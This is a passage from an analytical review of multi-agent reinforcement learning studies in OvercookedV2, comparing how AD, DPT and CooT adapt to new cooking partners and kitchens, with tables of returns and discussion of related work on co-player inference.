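| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The paper's text gives averages of 12.4 for DPT and 5.5 for random play, but the detailed results show that these are other methods' figures for individual kitchens.

The overall averages hide how little the ego agent mattered. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the results follow the pattern below.

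| Partner family | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | 0 | 0 | −4.6 to 0 |
| Territory | 0 | 0 | −5.0 to 0 |
| Assembly line | 9.8 to 12.0 | 10.0 to 12.0 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| Utility-greedy | 40 | 40 | 35.2 to 40 |

A utility-greedy partner evidently delivers two soups whether or not anyone helps. With partners from the recipe-aware and territory families, neither AD nor DPT ever scored. The two agents learned from different targets, yet their averages in each of these kitchens are identical to one decimal place, which suggests that the partner determined the result. Their small lead over random play may not reflect better cooking, since a random cook sometimes presses the recipe button and loses 5 points.

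A score of 0 could mean that the agent failed to adapt, or that no agent could have scored with that partner. Jing and colleagues report raw returns without the best-response returns that would show which. Wang and colleagues exclude any partner whose best response earned nothing.

In the other two kitchens, the trained agents' scores differed clearly from those of random play. In Demo Cook Wide, random play averaged 0.2, AD 5.5 and DPT 9.1. In Test-Time Wide, random play scored 0, AD −7.9 and DPT −15.9. With recipe-aware partners, DPT fell to −23.4, equivalent to more than one wrong delivery per episode. DPT had learned to make soup but was apparently delivering the wrong kind.

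The trained agents score about the same as random play only because of Test-Time Wide. Without it, AD averages 11.3 in familiar kitchens and DPT 12.0, compared with 8.9 for random play. The paper's claim that these methods often do worse than random play therefore depends heavily on one of the six cases.

The claim is better supported in new kitchens, though the results there may be due more to the layout than to the partner. In one test kitchen, the pot and the serving hatch have swapped positions compared with the only kitchen the agents trained in. A utility-greedy partner earned 17.9 points there with a random cook, but only 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT, so the trained agents were probably getting in the way.

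### Flat curves, and attempts to fix them

An agent can adapt and still score low if it starts badly, so Jing and colleagues plotted the return in each of the 100 episodes with a partner. The curves were flat in almost every combination of kitchen and partner family.

They also subtracted the average of the first 20 episodes from the average of the last 20, and found only small gains. This measure would miss fast adaptation. In Coordination Ring, CooT gained about 12 points after its first episode and then levelled off. By this measure, that would be a gain of only 0.6, because 19 of the first 20 episodes already include the improvement. The episode-by-episode curves would show such a jump, so they are the stronger evidence.

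The agents may have lacked information about the partner. The designers added the partner's true actions to the input and, separately, replaced AD's transformer with a recurrent network. The table shows the average returns in the two most informative kitchens.

| Version | Test-Time Wide | Demo Cook Wide |
|---|---|---|
| AD | −7.9 | 5.5 |
| AD with partner actions | −3.6 | 6.7 |
| AD with recurrent memory | −6.5 | 6.0 |
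| DPT | −15.9 | 9.1 |
| DPT with partner actions | −11.8 | 9.4 |

Partner actions reduced the losses in Test-Time Wide, but the curves stayed flat. The results for individual families were mixed. According to the paper's text, partner actions raised DPT's score with territory partners in Demo Cook Wide from 2.8 to 9.4, but the results table shows a fall from 9.4 to 6.8. In new kitchens, partner actions lowered AD's average from 2.6 to −0.5.

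A longer record helped DPT more than AD. DPT's average in Test-Time Wide rose from −15.9 with 500 steps of context to −8.7 with 2,000, while AD's fell from −7.9 to −8.8. Contexts of up to 10,000 steps, or about 100 episodes, helped somewhat in moderately difficult settings but didn't solve the hardest ones. A network with three times as many layers and five times as much training scored modestly better, but its curves were also flat. Training the networks to also predict the next observation didn't solve the problem either.

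AMAGO-Offline is the most informative of these checks because it is trained to maximise reward. It also failed to show clear adaptation, so the cloning loss can't be the only cause of the failure. But it learned from a fixed set of recordings, whereas the recurrent agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues played their own games during training.

### New individuals and new kinds

Hand-written partners may be too different from trained ones. To check this, Jing and colleagues also tested AD and DPT with unseen partners that had learned by reinforcement learning. Scores in familiar kitchens were moderately better, but still improved little from one episode to the next. The switch to hand-written partners therefore explains some of the low scores, but not the lack of improvement across episodes.

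Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*. They trained AD in one OvercookedV2 kitchen, with and without an extra loss term that makes the network's summaries of different games with the same partner more similar. With full histories, the standard version averaged 14.0 points with familiar partners and −19.1 with held-out ones. With the extra term, the averages were 15.9 and −20.2. The term improved scores with familiar partners in all three training runs, but its effect with held-out partners ranged from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 13.

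They also trained probes to predict a partner's behaviour from the network's summary. The extra term made the probes more accurate, but even with familiar partners their error was 0.054, worse than the 0.043 from always guessing the average behaviour. Dai and colleagues point out that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent. Still, the result is consistent with a network that has learned to cook in a way that suits its training partners without learning much about who they are.

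### A sequence model that does identify its opponent

Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer a partner's policy under realistic shifts, whatever their design or training. But in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models that adapt to an opponent within a single episode, so this can't be a limit on sequence models in general.

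Their game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores higher in any one round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each training opponent followed a fixed strategy described by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, and its only information about its opponent was the history of play. Over an episode of 100 rounds, it identified the opponent's strategy and switched to the best response.

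Weis and colleagues then trained agents against a mixture of these fixed strategies and other learning agents. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When they were told at the start which strategy or type of opponent they faced, they learned to defect against each other. The explanation is that when an agent adapts during play, its opponent can steer it towards cooperating. When two such agents try to steer each other, both become more cooperative. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to learn how to adapt, so this process never starts.

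That benefit comes from the players' conflicting interests and doesn't carry over directly to a kitchen where they share one reward. The experiment does show that a history can replace a label when training makes the history useful. But the conditions were favourable, because each round revealed both players' moves and training sampled the whole range of five-number strategies from which the test opponents came. An opponent whose choices depended on events ten rounds earlier would be a different kind of player, comparable to the hand-written cooks.

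### Why does CooT's evidence point the other way?

No experiment has run CooT in ICRL4AHT or trained AD on CooT's recordings, so the two studies differ in several ways at once.

| Difference | CooT | ICRL4AHT | Has anyone isolated its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent's view | The whole kitchen | Five by five cells | No |
| Test partners | Trained with private rewards, like most training partners | Hand-written, unlike any training partner | Partly, with unseen trained partners |
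| Context during training | Play by finished responders | A learner's progress | No |
| Usual length of the record | 1,000 steps | 500 steps | Yes, up to 10,000 steps |
| Measure of success | Share of the best response's return, and returns by episode | Raw return, and returns by episode | No |

Conditioning on history can't help an agent that rarely saw its partner. The largest kitchen in the benchmark has 81 cells, and a cook sees at most 25 of them. Adding the partner's actions to the input only partly helps, because "interact" could mean picking up an onion or serving a soup, and the agent can't tell which if the partner is out of sight.

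Agents with a limited view can still coordinate in these kitchens. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write cooking policies as programs, test them in self-play and revise them. Each program had only a limited view and a private memory. The researchers then paired programs from independent runs in the same six kitchens. In Test-Time Wide, where AD and DPT lost points, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points with strangers and 231 with the partner from their own run. Ordinary self-play agents averaged −30 with strangers.

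These partners had also been written to coordinate with strangers, and both sides could adjust, so they were much easier to work with than a hand-written cook that blocks a passage. The result shows that a limited view alone doesn't cause failure in these kitchens, but it doesn't show whether AD or DPT would have adapted with a full view.

People are the only partners CooT was tested with that differ in kind from those in its training data. In Coordination Ring, Wang and colleagues found that it averaged 63.5 points with people, compared with 53.0 for MEP and 51.0 for the plain clone. People rated its adaptivity 3.1, slightly above MEP's 2.9. These results are encouraging, but human players also adjust to the agent, which hand-written partners largely don't. The results therefore don't show that the record of earlier games would help with an unfamiliar kind of partner that doesn't adjust.

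CooT's training contexts show a competent responder playing with one partner throughout, while AD's show a learner changing over time. The way the designers recorded that learner may have hidden what AD was supposed to learn. The learner practised in 1,024 copies of the kitchen at once, but each history follows just one copy, so it leaves out almost all the experience behind the learner's improvement. Jing and colleagues kept the 128 histories with the best combination of final score and improvement, but this partly selects for luck because all 1,024 follow the same learner.

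AD's usual window covers about five of the 146 episodes in a history. A learner that climbs steadily from 0 to 40 points gains little more than one point over five episodes. The easiest thing for the network to learn is to keep playing at the level shown in the window, which would produce a flat curve even if it could recognise its partner. This resembles latching, except that the network would be repeating its own level of skill. Much longer windows have only a weak effect, which suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

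DPT avoids this problem because its targets always come from the finished agent. But it has no record of the current episode, while the finished agent had a recurrent memory. In Test-Time Wide, the recipe display is near the bottom of the kitchen and the pots are at the top. A DPT cook at the pot may not be able to see the recipe and can't remember it, which could explain why DPT lost more points than AD. CooT also has little memory of the current episode, but it sees the whole kitchen.

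These explanations are conjectures based on how the designers built the data. None of the attempted fixes tests them, because every version, including AMAGO-Offline, learned from the same recordings. Jing and colleagues instead conjecture that networks need a component dedicated to modelling the partner.

CooT's lead over cloning is only partly evidence of adaptation, as its first-episode scores showed. Wang and colleagues tested adaptation more directly by switching partners in Coordination Ring, where CooT took between one and six episodes to reach its usual return with the new partner. ICRL4AHT keeps the same partner throughout, and in most of its familiar kitchens a change in the ego agent's behaviour would barely affect the score. Running both methods with the same partners, once with a full view and once with a limited one, would separate the effect of the view from that of the method.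 Dividing each return by that of the partner's best response would also show where there was room to improve.
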